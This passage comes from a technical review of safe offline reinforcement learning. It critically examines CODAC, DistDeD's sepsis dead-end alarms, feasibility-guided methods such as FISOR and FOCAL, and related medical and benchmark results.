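CODAC's predictions were too low in every case, as intended, and so were its CVaR predictions in the version with random penalties. O-RAAC's predictions were all too high, as expected for a method that restrains only the policy. But CODAC's predictions are a poor guide to how well a policy will do, since the policy trained on the third dataset had the lowest prediction and the highest actual return. The results are also averages over ten states, so they can't confirm that the bound holds for every action and quantile.

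An ablation strongly suggests that the penalty is necessary. On three datasets that mix medium and expert data, CODAC's normalised scores were 93.6, 111.9 and 111.3 with the penalty, and 12.1, 25.8 and 5.9 without it. The penalty also widened the gap between recorded and unfamiliar actions in more than 90 per cent of the sampled combinations of state, action and quantile level.

The right penalty strength is much harder to find. CODAC adjusts β during training using a scale and a threshold that the user must choose. The best scale ranged from 0.1 to 10 across the D4RL datasets, and the navigation tasks used 0.01. Ma and colleagues chose these settings by running the trained policies in the simulator and keeping the settings that worked best. A hospital with only old records can't test policies this way. They also tuned CODAC for each D4RL dataset but ran CQL and O-RAAC with default settings,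 which favours CODAC in the comparison. The scores therefore show what CODAC can achieve with well-chosen settings, but not whether an offline user could find them.

### Should the tails get a larger penalty?

A more recent objection is that the constant shift has the wrong shape. Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call it "uniform pessimism" and argue that some quantiles need more caution than others. Near a quantile, the distribution function rises with a slope equal to the probability density f, so an error of ε in its height moves the quantile by about ε/f. With N observations, the standard error of the τ-quantile after one update is, for large N, at most about

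$$\frac{\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}}{f\sqrt N}$$

f is usually small in the tails. For 100 returns drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 0.13 for the median, 0.17 for the 10 per cent quantile and 0.37 for the 1 per cent quantile. A constant shift large enough for the 1 per cent quantile is therefore about three times what the median needs. CODAC's theorem has this problem because ζ is the lowest density anywhere in the distribution.

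Iwaki and Osogami replace the constant with a penalty φ that depends on the level:

$$F^{-1}_{\text{new}}(\tau)=F^{-1}(\tau)-\varphi(s,a,\tau)$$

They call this *distorted distributional evaluation*. Subtracting the same φ from two distributions leaves the differences between them unchanged, so repeated updates still converge when γ is below 1. To make one update pessimistic at a given level with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

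$$\varphi(s,a,\tau)\ge\frac1f\left(\frac{\ln(2mk/\delta)}{2N}\right)^{1/2}$$

with f taken close to the quantile, and m and k again the numbers of states and actions. This condition exaggerates the difference between tail and centre, since it drops the factor $\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}$. In the normal example it calls for 15 times as much caution at the 1 per cent quantile as at the median.

Nobody knows f for the true distribution, so the practical method trains ten networks and uses their disagreement instead:

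$$\varphi(s,a,\tau)=\beta\,\hat\sigma(s,a,\tau)$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ten estimates of that quantile. With β = 0.5, the penalty lowers a quantile by 0.2 when $\hat\sigma$ = 0.4 and by 0.05 when $\hat\sigma$ = 0.1. The networks should disagree more when data are scarce or the density is low, so the penalty should be larger in both cases.

Networks trained on the same record can also agree on a wrong answer. If all ten predict certain success for a3, their disagreement is zero and so is the penalty. The training loss also subtracts the penalty only from the targets of recorded actions, so when nobody took a3 at H, nothing directly lowers its value, however much the networks disagree. CODAC's penalty covers unrecorded actions as well.

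The lower tail is also not always the hardest part of the distribution to estimate. In the failure problem, the return after a2 is −1 for 40 per cent of patients and 0 for the rest. In a sample of 100 patients, the observed share of deaths will usually be between 30 and 50 per cent, so only the quantiles between those levels are uncertain. The 1 per cent quantile will almost always be −1. For a1, which fails 5 per cent of the time, the uncertain quantiles are in the lower tail. A penalty that varies with the quantile level makes sense in both cases, but it should be largest near the level where the quantile jumps from −1 to 0.

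Iwaki and Osogami compared their method with CODAC on one task, a simulated inventory problem, using data from a trained expert mixed with data from a random policy. They tried five settings for their method and six for CODAC, and ran the best of each with ten random seeds. Their method learned more steadily and finished with a higher mean and CVaR. But it also averaged the predictions of ten networks, which can stabilise training whatever the shape of the penalty. They report no test of the same ten networks with a constant shift, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

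## Combining both ideas: distributional dead-end discovery

Killian and colleagues use conservative return distributions to raise alarms, whereas CODAC uses them to choose actions. Their method, Distributional Dead-end Discovery (DistDeD), keeps DeD's two auxiliary problems, one about failure and one about success, but estimates a distribution of returns for each treatment instead of a single value. A penalty lowers the estimates during training, and the alarm depends only on the worst part of each distribution. In intensive-care records, DistDeD flagged far more of the patients who died than DeD did, and flagged them earlier, but it also flagged far more of the patients who survived.

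### How DistDeD raises a flag

DistDeD trains two implicit quantile networks, one for the failure return $Z_D$, which lies between −1 and 0, and one for the success return $Z_R$, which lies between 0 and 1. There is no discounting. The training loss is the quantile loss plus β times the penalty from Conservative Q-Learning. For each new state of a patient, the program then goes through four steps:

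1. Draw 1,000 returns from each network for each of the 25 treatments.
2. Average the lowest fraction α of these returns, which gives $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_D)$ and $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_R)$.
3. Flag a treatment if the first average is at or below $\delta_D$ and the second is at or below $\delta_R$.
4. Flag the state if the median averages over all 25 treatments meet the same two conditions.

The last two steps are DeD's own, with CVaR in place of the Q-value.

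The choice of α doesn't affect training, so a hospital could change α to adjust the number of alarms without retraining the networks. Killian and colleagues could have trained the networks to favour low-risk actions, but decided against it because an offline learner can't collect new data to recover from a poor modelling choice.

DeD's security condition carries over in theory. CVaR is never above the mean of the same distribution, so

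$$-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_D)\;\ge\;-Q_D\;\ge\;P_D+F_D$$

and a policy that keeps $\pi(s,a)\le 1+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_D(s,a))$ satisfies the condition. The new cap can be impossible to obey, though. At the junction H in the five-state example, with α = 0.1, the caps are 0.5 for a1 and zero for a2 and a3. A policy's probabilities must add up to one, and these caps allow only 0.5. With α = 0.5 the caps are 0.9, 0.2 and 0, which a policy can satisfy.

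The first inequality also compares two summaries of the same distribution, so it can't correct an error in that distribution, such as one that makes a3 look certain to succeed.

### Why the alarm comes earlier

Suppose a patient's risk of death doubles every four hours, whichever treatment the doctors choose, and the alarm threshold is −0.5.

| Hours before last record | Risk of death | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
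|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | −0.02 | −0.2 |
| 16 | 4% | −0.04 | −0.4 |
| 12 | 8% | −0.08 | −0.8 |
| 8 | 16% | −0.16 | −1 |
| 4 | 32% | −0.32 | −1 |
| 0 | 64% | −0.64 | −1 |

An alarm based on CVaR goes off 12 hours before the end, while one based on the mean goes off only at the last record. When the return has only two values, CVaR is the negative of the risk divided by α, with a minimum of −1, so at α = 0.1 a threshold of −0.5 corresponds to a risk of 5 per cent. An alarm based on the mean with a threshold of −0.05 would go off at the same hour.

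### Life-Gate with neural networks

Killian and colleagues first compared the two methods on the Life-Gate grid, this time with neural networks instead of tables. They trained both on a million transitions from a random policy that started at positions all over the grid. Then they wrote three routes by hand and ran the two that cross the dead-end region 10,000 times, with some randomness in the moves. DistDeD, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, raised a flag three steps earlier than DeD on average.

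The thresholds were −0.5 for DistDeD and −0.15 for DeD. If the value estimates were exact, DistDeD would flag a state at a risk of 5 per cent and DeD at 15 per cent, so part of the three-step lead may come from DistDeD's more sensitive threshold.

But DeD was also late by its own threshold, tending to flag danger only when the agent was well inside the dead-end region. In the cells just to the left of the region, the rightward drift already makes the true value −0.4 or lower, well past that threshold. DeD's network probably underestimated the risk in these cells, even though the random policy had tried every action. All 10,000 runs followed dangerous routes, so they don't measure how often either method raises a false alarm.

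### Earlier warnings in intensive care

The medical test used MIMIC-IV, the newer database from the Boston hospital. Killian and colleagues selected 6,188 adults with sepsis from its medical intensive-care unit, about a third as many patients as in the DeD study. Of these, 836 (13.5 per cent) died within 48 hours of their last observation. The team divided the records into one-hour steps, instead of the DeD study's four-hour steps, with 42 measurements per step and a marker for each missing measurement. At each step, a network designed for irregularly timed data condensed the patient's measurements so far into 55 numbers. The test set was a fifth of the patients, 1,070 survivors and 167 non-survivors.

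Killian and colleagues report that DistDeD gave warning 10 hours earlier than DeD on average, and up to 20 hours earlier with some values of α. This lead is less impressive because it was very similar for survivors and non-survivors, so an earlier flag didn't single out the patients who would die. The lead can also be measured only for patients whom both methods flag, and at its standard thresholds DeD never flagged 59 per cent of the non-survivors.

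This comparison also depends on the thresholds. The researchers chose DistDeD's thresholds (−0.5 and 0.5) by looking at the new validation patients, but they took DeD's yellow-flag thresholds (−0.15 and 0.85) from the 2021 study, which used different patients and longer time steps.

A fairer comparison covers all thresholds. Each threshold gives a detection rate, the share of non-survivors with at least one flag during their stay, and a false-alarm rate, the same share among survivors. Plotting one against the other produces a *ROC curve*. The area under it, the *AUC*, is about 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It can also be read as the chance that a randomly chosen non-survivor gets a worse score than a randomly chosen survivor. Killian and colleagues swept 100 thresholds and tested the penalty and the distributions separately:

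| | Expected values | Return distributions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.663 (DeD) | 0.774 |
| Penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 (DistDeD) |

The 20 per cent increase in detection reported in the abstract is the relative increase in AUC, from 0.663 for DeD to 0.791 for DistDeD. In 100 random pairs of a non-survivor and a survivor, DistDeD would rank about 79 correctly and DeD about 66.

With 167 deaths in the test set, the standard error of each AUC is roughly 0.02. The gap between DeD and the other three is much too large to be explained by which patients happened to be in the test set, but the differences among those three are about one standard error. Killian and colleagues describe the distributional figures as the mean over all values of α in one place and as the maximum in another. If they are maxima, choosing the best of 50 settings on the test patients inflates them slightly.

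### How many survivors get a flag

An appendix to the paper gives the rates at DistDeD's fixed thresholds for different values of α. The last column follows from the size of the test set.

| Method | Non-survivors missed | Survivors flagged | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeD | 59.3% | 11.0% | 37% |
| DistDeD, α = 1 | 41.9% | 16.3% | 36% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 22.8% | 34.0% | 26% |
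| DistDeD, α = 0.3 | 15.6% | 45.6% | 22% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 9.0% | 69.6% | 17% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.05 | 4.8% | 79.9% | 16% |

At α = 0.1, DistDeD misses 15 of the 167 non-survivors, compared with 99 for DeD, but it also flags about 744 of the 1,070 survivors. As a result, 17 per cent of flagged patients died, only slightly more than the 13.5 per cent for the whole group. Nurses would have little reason to react to an alarm that goes off for seven in ten survivors. The absence of a flag is more informative, because only about 4 per cent of unflagged patients died, compared with 9 per cent under DeD.

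The row for α = 1 is better evidence for DistDeD. DistDeD's flags there are about as reliable as DeD's, and they cover 97 of the patients who died, compared with 68 for DeD. At α = 1, however, CVaR is the mean, so this version gives no extra weight to bad outcomes.

Killian and colleagues leave the choice of α to clinicians, who can weigh early warnings against false alarms. They argue that a higher detection rate counteracts the extra false alarms. That depends on what staff do when a flag appears. 744 false alarms may be acceptable if each leads only to an extra examination, but they would not be if each led to a risky change of treatment.

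### CVaR as another way to set the threshold

Killian and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the use of worst-case outcomes. The definitions suggest otherwise. Let p be the probability of failure in a distribution whose only values are −1 and 0, so that $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=-\min(1,p/\alpha)$. For any threshold δ from −1 up to, but not including, 0,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\delta\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\min\Bigl(1,\frac p\alpha\Bigr)\ge-\delta\;\Longleftrightarrow\;p\ge-\alpha\delta\;\Longleftrightarrow\;-p\le\alpha\delta$$

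The middle step works because −δ is at most 1, so capping p/α at 1 doesn't affect whether it reaches −δ. Since the mean return is −p, an alarm that goes off when CVaR is at or below δ is equivalent to one that goes off when the mean is at or below αδ.

The rest of DistDeD preserves this equivalence. CVaR never rises when p rises, so ordering the 25 treatments by p also orders them by CVaR, and the median CVaR is the CVaR of the treatment with the median p. In the success problem, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_R)$ is $1-\min(1,p/\alpha)$, and the threshold sweep sets $\delta_R=1+\delta_D$, which gives the same condition on p. Both rules flag the same hours, and a patient is flagged if any hour is, so both rules also flag the same patients.

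Every point on the ROC curve for CVaR is therefore also on the curve for the mean, but the CVaR curve can lack the points for strict thresholds, which flag only the patients at highest risk. As δ runs from −1 to 0, the matching threshold for the mean runs only from −α to 0. With α = 0.1, a patient with a 10 per cent risk and one with a 90 per cent risk both have a CVaR of −1, so no CVaR threshold can flag the second without the first.

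The argument holds for whatever p a network has learned, even if it is wrong, as long as the learned distribution has only the two values. A real quantile network outputs a smooth curve that includes some returns between them, so its CVaR can differ slightly from a function of its mean. Any gain from looking at the tail would have to come from this approximation error.

The appendix figures fit this account. All the DistDeD rows use a threshold of −0.5, so lowering α from 1 to 0.05 should be equivalent to lowering the required risk from 50 to 2.5 per cent. Varying α alone should then trace nearly the same ROC curve as varying the threshold. Joining the published rates for all 20 values of α with straight lines gives an area under the curve of about 0.77, close to the reported 0.791. However, every setting flags at least 16 per cent of survivors, so the curve below that rate is only a straight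 line.

### Better estimates

If CVaR only moves the threshold, the higher AUC has to come from the estimates. In the row for α = 0.3, DistDeD's threshold corresponds to a risk of 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, the same as DeD's, so two accurate methods would flag the same patients. But DistDeD missed 15.6 per cent of the non-survivors, compared with 59.3 per cent for DeD. Even at α = 1, where DistDeD nominally requires a risk of 50 per cent, it flagged more patients than DeD did at 15 per cent.

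Lower values alone can't explain DistDeD's higher AUC, because subtracting the same amount from every estimate would leave the order of the patients unchanged. DistDeD must also rank patients better. Most of DeD's weakness seems to lie among the patients it doesn't flag. At its standard thresholds, DeD flags 40.7 per cent of non-survivors and 11 per cent of survivors. Ranking patients at random within the flagged and unflagged groups would still give an AUC of 0.649, close to DeD's actual 0.663. Loosening DeD's thresholds is therefore little better than flagging more patients at random. Overestimation would produce this pattern if it had pushed most of DeD's values up towards 0, where noise decides the order. Fatemi and colleagues warned of such overestimation in 2021.

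The ablation supports the same conclusion. Adding the penalty to DeD, without distributions or CVaR, raised the AUC by 0.106, which is 82 per cent of DistDeD's total gain. Switching to distributions without the penalty raised it by 0.111. Together the two changes raised it by only 0.128, so they largely solve the same problem.

The penalty helps because it lowers the estimated values of unrecorded treatments, as intended. The benefit of the distributions is harder to explain. Learning all the quantiles may give the network a richer training signal, as seems to happen in Atari games. Differences in network size and tuning may also contribute. DistDeD's networks had 16 units in each layer, compared with 64 in DeD's, and a smaller network may overfit less when only 627 of the training patients died. Killian and colleagues also describe 100 rounds of automated tuning for DistDeD and none for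 DeD.

They report that DistDeD beat DeD at every value of α they tried, including α = 1, where the alarm gives the tail no extra weight. CVaR would no longer be equivalent to a shifted threshold in a problem with more than two outcomes, such as death, disability and full recovery.

### When the penalty is too strong

Tuning gave a penalty weight of β = 0.035, which helped a great deal. When Killian and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, performance fell sharply. At 0.1 and 0.2, DistDeD beat DeD only for some values of α, and at 0.3 and 0.4 it was worse than DeD at every α. (The paper once prints the tuned weight as 0.35, but that can't be right given these results.)

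The tabular form of the penalty, which changes an estimate by $-\beta(\mu/\pi_b-1)$, suggests why. With 25 treatments and a uniform μ, each treatment has a μ of 0.04. In some state, doctors might give one treatment to half of the patients and another to 1 per cent.

| β | Correction, common treatment | Correction, rare treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | +0.03 | −0.11 |
| 0.2 | +0.18 | −0.60 |
| 0.4 | +0.37 | −1.20 |

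The corrections in a quantile network will differ, but at β = 0.2 a harmless treatment could appear to carry a 60 per cent risk only because doctors seldom use it. A deadly treatment that they use often would look safer than it is, and the estimates would then reflect the doctors' habits more than the patients' condition.

The median rule makes this worse. It protected DeD against a few inflated values, but under a strong penalty the typical error is an underestimate, and it affects every rare treatment at once. Suppose doctors almost always choose from the same five treatments in some state. The penalty lowers the values of the other 20, so the median is one of those 20, and a flag may appear although all five treatments in use are safe. This could easily happen with vasopressors, which only 36 per cent of these patients ever received. If the lowest of the five dose levels means no drug,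 20 of the 25 treatments include a vasopressor. The rule could flag a fairly healthy patient because of low values for drugs that no doctor would have considered.

A small α enlarges the error. By the same formula as before, exaggerating the risk by 2 percentage points exaggerates the CVaR score by up to 0.2 when α = 0.1. Killian and colleagues found that results varied more with α when β was large. Related work has also had trouble with excessive caution. Zhang and colleagues show that an online method that judges danger by its task policy can mistake safe states for dead ends when it hasn't explored them enough.

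Choosing β is easier for an alarm than for a treatment policy. The validation records contain the patients' outcomes, so a hospital can measure how well an alarm predicts death without changing anyone's treatment. But the measurement is rough because the validation set contains only 42 deaths.

### Training on fewer patients

DistDeD might need more data because it estimates a distribution, which is more complicated than a single number. Killian and colleagues retrained both methods on random subsets of the training set, keeping the proportion of deaths the same, and tested them on the same patients as before.

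| Share of training data | DistDeD, AUC | DeD, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.685 | 0.535 |
| 25% | 0.706 | 0.608 |
| 50% | 0.699 | 0.644 |
| 75% | 0.702 | 0.644 |
| 100% | 0.791 | 0.663 |

Trained on a tenth of the data, about 464 patients and 63 deaths, DistDeD did better than DeD trained on all of it. DeD trained on the same tenth was close to random guessing.

In the table, DistDeD's AUC hardly changes between 25 and 75 per cent of the data, then jumps by 0.09 when the last quarter is added. DeD gains only 0.02 from the same patients. More data rarely has so sudden an effect. It is more likely that the tuning suited the full training set or that the final run was lucky. At 75 per cent of the data, DistDeD's advantage over DeD is 0.06, less than half its advantage with the full data. Repeated runs with different random samples would show which gap is more typical.

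### Why CODAC's guarantee doesn't apply

DistDeD uses a penalty from the same line of work as CODAC, but CODAC's guarantee does not apply to it. The theorem of Ma and colleagues assumes discounting and a smooth distribution, while the failure problem is undiscounted and its distribution is not smooth.

The jump between −1 and 0 is the more serious obstacle. Suppose a treatment fails 30 per cent of the time but failed in 28 of 100 recorded patients. The estimate of p is off by only 0.02, but at τ = 0.29 the true quantile is −1 and the estimated one is 0, an error as large as the whole range of returns. A constant shift large enough to guard against this would lower every quantile by 1, making every treatment look certain to fail.

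Removing the discount factor is a problem even when every hospital stay ends, because the total shift then grows with the number of steps remaining. The median record in this cohort has 42 hourly steps, so a shift of 0.01 per step would lower the estimate by 0.42 at the start of that stay. A patient whose condition never changed would look much sicker on arrival than on the last day.

For two-valued returns, a guarantee about p would be more useful than one about quantiles. If an estimate of p were never more than ε too low, the CVaR would never be more than ε/α too high. Killian and colleagues prove no such bound. Their inequality shows that CVaR is more conservative than the mean of the same learned distribution, but only their experiments provide evidence that the distribution itself is conservative enough.

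### Since 2023

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or direct successor of DistDeD, although a small study could be easy to miss. Killian's project page, *safety critical offline rl*, lists only the 2021 and 2023 papers. It mentions diabetes as another possible use, but the medical experiments in both papers concern sepsis. Other researchers have cited the work, including in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023), a paper on Q-learning for critical care.

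In 2023 Killian and colleagues wrote that they were applying DistDeD to real healthcare problems with clinicians, and that it was not yet ready for use. Their code is public and researchers can apply for access to MIMIC-IV, so others could repeat the experiment. The most useful addition would be to compare DistDeD with an equally tuned version of DeD that includes the penalty, measuring how early each raises flags at the same false-alarm rate.

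## Finding unrecoverable states from recorded constraint violations

DeD and DistDeD learn from how each episode ended. Robots and driving simulators usually also log a safety cost at every step, such as 1 whenever a car is off the road. These costs show where each violation happened, so a learner can use them to estimate which states make a violation unavoidable.

### A limit on the total or a demand on every state

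Most methods that use recorded costs solve a constrained Markov decision process, which limits expected total cost. A common approach trains the policy to maximise return minus a weighted cost, and raises the weight while the cost exceeds the limit. The weight, the value estimates and the policy are all updated together, so an error in one spreads to the others. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, tried three limits on several such methods and found that most of the methods were very sensitive to the choice of limit. In some cases, lowering the limit raised the final cost.

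A limit on expected cost is a *soft* constraint because it allows some violations, while a *hard* constraint allows none at any step. Requiring an expected future cost of zero from every state would impose a hard constraint, but this works badly with learned values. Costs are never negative, so the true value of a perfectly safe state is 0, and any overestimate makes the state look unsafe.

### The worst violation still to come

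The alternative is to measure violations on a scale that goes below zero. Let h(s) be positive if state s violates the constraint and zero or negative if it doesn't. The value of a state is then the worst h that the best policy will meet from there on:

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\,\max_{t\ge 0}\,h(s_t)$$

If $V_h^*(s)\le 0$, some policy can satisfy the constraint at every later step, and the state is *feasible*. Otherwise it is *infeasible*. The definition comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory.

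For example, suppose a car must not cross a stop line, and h is the number of metres it has gone past the line (negative before it). At 20 metres per second, with maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If the line is 30 metres ahead, $V_h^*$ is −5 and the state is feasible. If the line is 20 metres ahead, $V_h^*$ is +5 and the car can no longer avoid crossing the line, although it has not crossed it yet.

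A learner can estimate these values from single transitions with the *feasible Bellman update*. $Q_h(s,a)$ is the same quantity as $V_h(s)$ with the first action fixed:

$$Q_h(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,\max\Bigl\{h(s),\;\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Bigr\}$$

With γ = 1, this sets the worst violation from the current state onward to the larger of the current violation and the smallest worst violation achievable later. With γ slightly below 1, repeated updates always converge to a single answer, which approaches the true one as γ approaches 1.

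### Why unlogged actions make hazards look small

The minimum in this update includes unlogged actions, so it tends to select underestimated hazards, just as the maximum in Q-learning tends to select overestimated values. In the five-state example, if the network wrongly predicts that the unlogged action a3 never leads to a violation, the junction H gets a hazard estimate of zero.

Zheng and colleagues avoid this by adapting the expectile from implicit Q-learning, using a lower expectile instead of an upper one. Their value function $V_h$ is a lower expectile (with τ = 0.9) of the hazards of the recorded actions, so it is close to the lowest of these hazards. $V_h(s')$ replaces the minimum in the update. An action that nobody took can no longer make a state look safe, but a state may now count as infeasible only because the record lacks the action that would have avoided the violation.

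The benchmark data contain costs but no h, so Zheng and colleagues set h to −1 for a step without cost and to 25 for a step with cost. Suppose that in some state braking avoids every violation (−1) and accelerating doesn't (25). If 80 per cent of the recorded drivers braked, the expectile is −0.3 and the state is classed as feasible. If half of them braked, the expectile is 1.6 and the state is classed as infeasible, although braking is just as safe as before. The classification changes at about 74 per cent. The expectile is therefore more cautious than a true minimum where safe actions are uncommon in the data.

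Discounting causes the opposite error. A state from which a violation is certain in n steps has the value $26\gamma^n-1$. With γ = 0.99, this falls below 0 when the violation is more than 324 steps away, so the state counts as feasible. That is harmless if the agent can still turn back later, but a state that is already unrecoverable that far ahead would be missed.

### From FISOR to FOCAL

FISOR (Feasibility-guided Safe Offline RL), the method of Zheng and colleagues, has a different aim in each kind of state. In feasible states it maximises reward among actions that keep the state feasible, and in infeasible states it ignores reward and reduces the violation. Its policy reweights the recorded actions:

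$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_b(a\mid s)\times\begin{cases}e^{3A_r(s,a)}\ \text{if } Q_h(s,a)\le 0,\ \text{else } 0 & \text{(feasible)}\\[2pt] e^{-5A_h(s,a)} & \text{(infeasible)}\end{cases}$$

The reward advantage $A_r=Q_r-V_r$ measures how much an action's reward value exceeds the state's. The hazard advantage $A_h=Q_h-V_h$ makes the same comparison for hazard, where higher is worse. A diffusion model learns the policy's action distribution, generates 16 candidate actions and runs the one with the lowest hazard. Training can estimate hazards, rewards and the policy in separate steps, which removes the instability caused by a penalty weight that changes during training.

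Removing the rule for infeasible states pushed the cost far above the limit in two navigation tasks, from 0.26 to 4.61 times the limit in CarButton1 and from 0.33 to 5.46 times in CarGoal2. The agents evidently spend time in states estimated to be infeasible and need a rule for getting out of them.

FOCAL (Feasibility-Optimized Conditional Actor Learning) keeps FISOR's estimates and changes how the policy uses them. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, object that exponential weights magnify errors. With FISOR's factor of 3, an advantage that is 0.5 too high gives an action about 4.5 times the weight it should have. FOCAL instead trains a network to output an action â close to the recorded action a, shifted in the direction that improves one of the two estimates:

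$$\text{feasible: }\;\|a-\hat a\|^2-w_r\,Q_r(s,\hat a)\qquad\qquad\text{infeasible: }\;\|a-\hat a\|^2+w_h\,Q_h(s,\hat a)$$

FOCAL's network produces an action in one pass, while a diffusion model refines an action over many passes. On a walking robot, 1,000 steps took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR. FOCAL also generates 16 candidate actions, but it discards those with a positive hazard and runs the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. In states close to the boundary, it samples from a narrower range of actions.

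During training, FOCAL discards any transition in which the state seems infeasible but the recorded action seems safe, on the grounds that the two estimates contradict each other. This looks like a mistake, because an expectile produces such pairs without any estimation error, as the braking example shows. When half of the drivers braked, FOCAL would discard the braking transitions and keep the accelerating ones. Keswani and colleagues found that fewer than 5 per cent of transitions were of this kind in one task, and that keeping them made little difference there. Discarding them could matter more in data where safe reactions to danger are rare.

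### Results on the DSRL benchmark

Both teams used DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a standard collection of recorded data for simulated robots and cars. Returns are scaled so that the worst episode in the data scores 0 and the best scores 1. A cost of 1 means the average episode exactly reaches the limit. The limit is a total cost of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other two groups. The table shows the averages that Keswani and colleagues report for 26 tasks.

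| Method | Safety-Gymnasium: return | cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym: return | cost | MetaDrive: return | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.49 | 7.67 | 0.72 | 10.58 | 0.40 | 3.21 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.61 | 3.65 | 0.63 | 2.09 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| FISOR | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Only FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the limit on every task. FOCAL's returns were clearly higher than FISOR's in the first two groups. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, FOCAL's cost was nearly three times FISOR's, and its return was no higher.

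These results don't show that either method satisfies a hard constraint, because the benchmark checks only average cost. FISOR is designed for zero cost, but its score of 0.83 on CarGoal1 means an average cost of 8.3 per episode. On CarGoal2, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 over three training runs with a standard deviation of 1.10, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit.

Keswani and colleagues also checked the hazard estimates directly. In three tasks, between 12.5 and 25.7 per cent of the steps before a violation had an action that FOCAL had classed as feasible. They acknowledge that FOCAL gives no guarantee for individual states.

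The estimates also depend on having violations to learn from. When trained on only the lowest-cost fifth of episodes, FOCAL stayed within the limit, but its return fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on one velocity task and from 0.83 to 0.27 on another.

Another approach tells the policy how much cost it may still incur, without using feasibility. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a sequence model to predict the recorded action from the history, the return still wanted and the cost still allowed. Few recorded episodes use up exactly the allowed budget, so earlier models of this kind had little data for the situation they would face in use. Su and colleagues delete every episode over the budget and relabel the rest to start with the full budget. With a budget of 20, an episode that cost 5 ends with 15 left.

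The B2R method met the cost limit in 35 of 38 DSRL tasks. In Safety-Gymnasium, it averaged a return of 0.42 and a cost of 0.73. Plain behaviour cloning on safe episodes had a similar cost (0.75) but a lower return (0.34). These figures are averages over three cost limits, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

When outcomes are random, deleting bad episodes also leaves in risky actions that happened to turn out well. Suppose doctors at H chose a1 for 70 per cent of patients and a2 for 30 per cent. After removing every patient who died, a2 still makes up 21 per cent of the remaining choices, because most patients survive it. A policy that copies the survivors' treatments fails 12.5 per cent of the time from H, while always choosing a1 fails 5 per cent of the time. The allowance doesn't help, since all the survivors look equally safe.

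### Staying where clinicians have been

In medicine, a policy can do harm by taking patients into conditions that the record doesn't cover, where any estimate of the consequences is a guess. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds a *guardian* to keep the policy away from these conditions. The guardian is a classifier that draws a tight boundary around all but a small fraction of the recorded combinations of patient state and treatment. Going outside this boundary carries a cost, and the policy must keep the expected total of this cost below a limit. Unlike CQL, which penalises unfamiliar treatments, the guardian also covers unfamiliar patient states that a series of ordinary treatments might lead to.

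Yan and colleagues applied this to 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-III. They built a model of how patients respond to fluids and vasopressors, then used it to train a policy to improve organ function, with two more limits to discourage oxygen saturation below 92 per cent and low urine output. They estimated the policy's mortality from old records at 1.38 per cent, against 6.32 per cent for the clinicians. No patient received the recommended treatments.

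The same algorithm without the guardian is a more informative comparison. It almost never agreed with the clinicians, and its fluid doses fluctuated about 76 times as much as theirs by the researchers' measure. Presumably it was exploiting errors in the patient model. Adding the guardian to CQL, which has its own protection against unfamiliar treatments, brought the policy closer to clinicians' choices but raised its estimated mortality from 4.86 to 5.53 per cent.

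A guardian of this kind can't detect dead ends, because many patients in the record were dying and their states are therefore familiar. In the five-state example, both D and the risky action a2 lie well inside the familiar region. Yan and colleagues also make all three of their limits soft, although they prove that under certain assumptions the policy will probably stay inside that region for a set number of steps.

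### Classifying states from success labels alone

Even without recorded costs, success and failure give some information about single decisions. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) calls a state *catastrophic* if no policy has any chance of success from it, and *feasible* if some policy does. FISOR uses "feasible" in a much stronger sense. If every episode ends in success or failure, the catastrophic states are exactly the dead ends.

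As with dead ends, a successful episode shows that success was still possible after each of its actions, but a failed episode doesn't show which actions made success impossible. The data therefore contain positive labels and unlabelled cases but no negative labels. Irpan and colleagues use statistical methods for this kind of data to score a Q-function without running its policy. One version of the score is the average Q-value over successful episodes minus the average over all episodes, which is high if the Q-function gives successful episodes much higher values than the rest.

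They also prove a bound. If a policy makes catastrophic choices at an average rate of ε over T steps, its success rate is at least

$$1-T(\varepsilon+c)$$

where c is the highest probability that chance alone turns a feasible choice into a catastrophic state. Randomness weakens this bound quickly. With T = 10 and c = 0.1, it guarantees nothing even for a policy that makes no mistakes.

In tests of 15 grasping policies on a real robot arm, the score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the policies' measured success rates, compared with 0.50 for the best older measure. In a simple branching game, the correlation was only 0.51, and it fell to 0.20 when a random action replaced the chosen one 80 per cent of the time.

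### Feasible sets and dead ends in a random world

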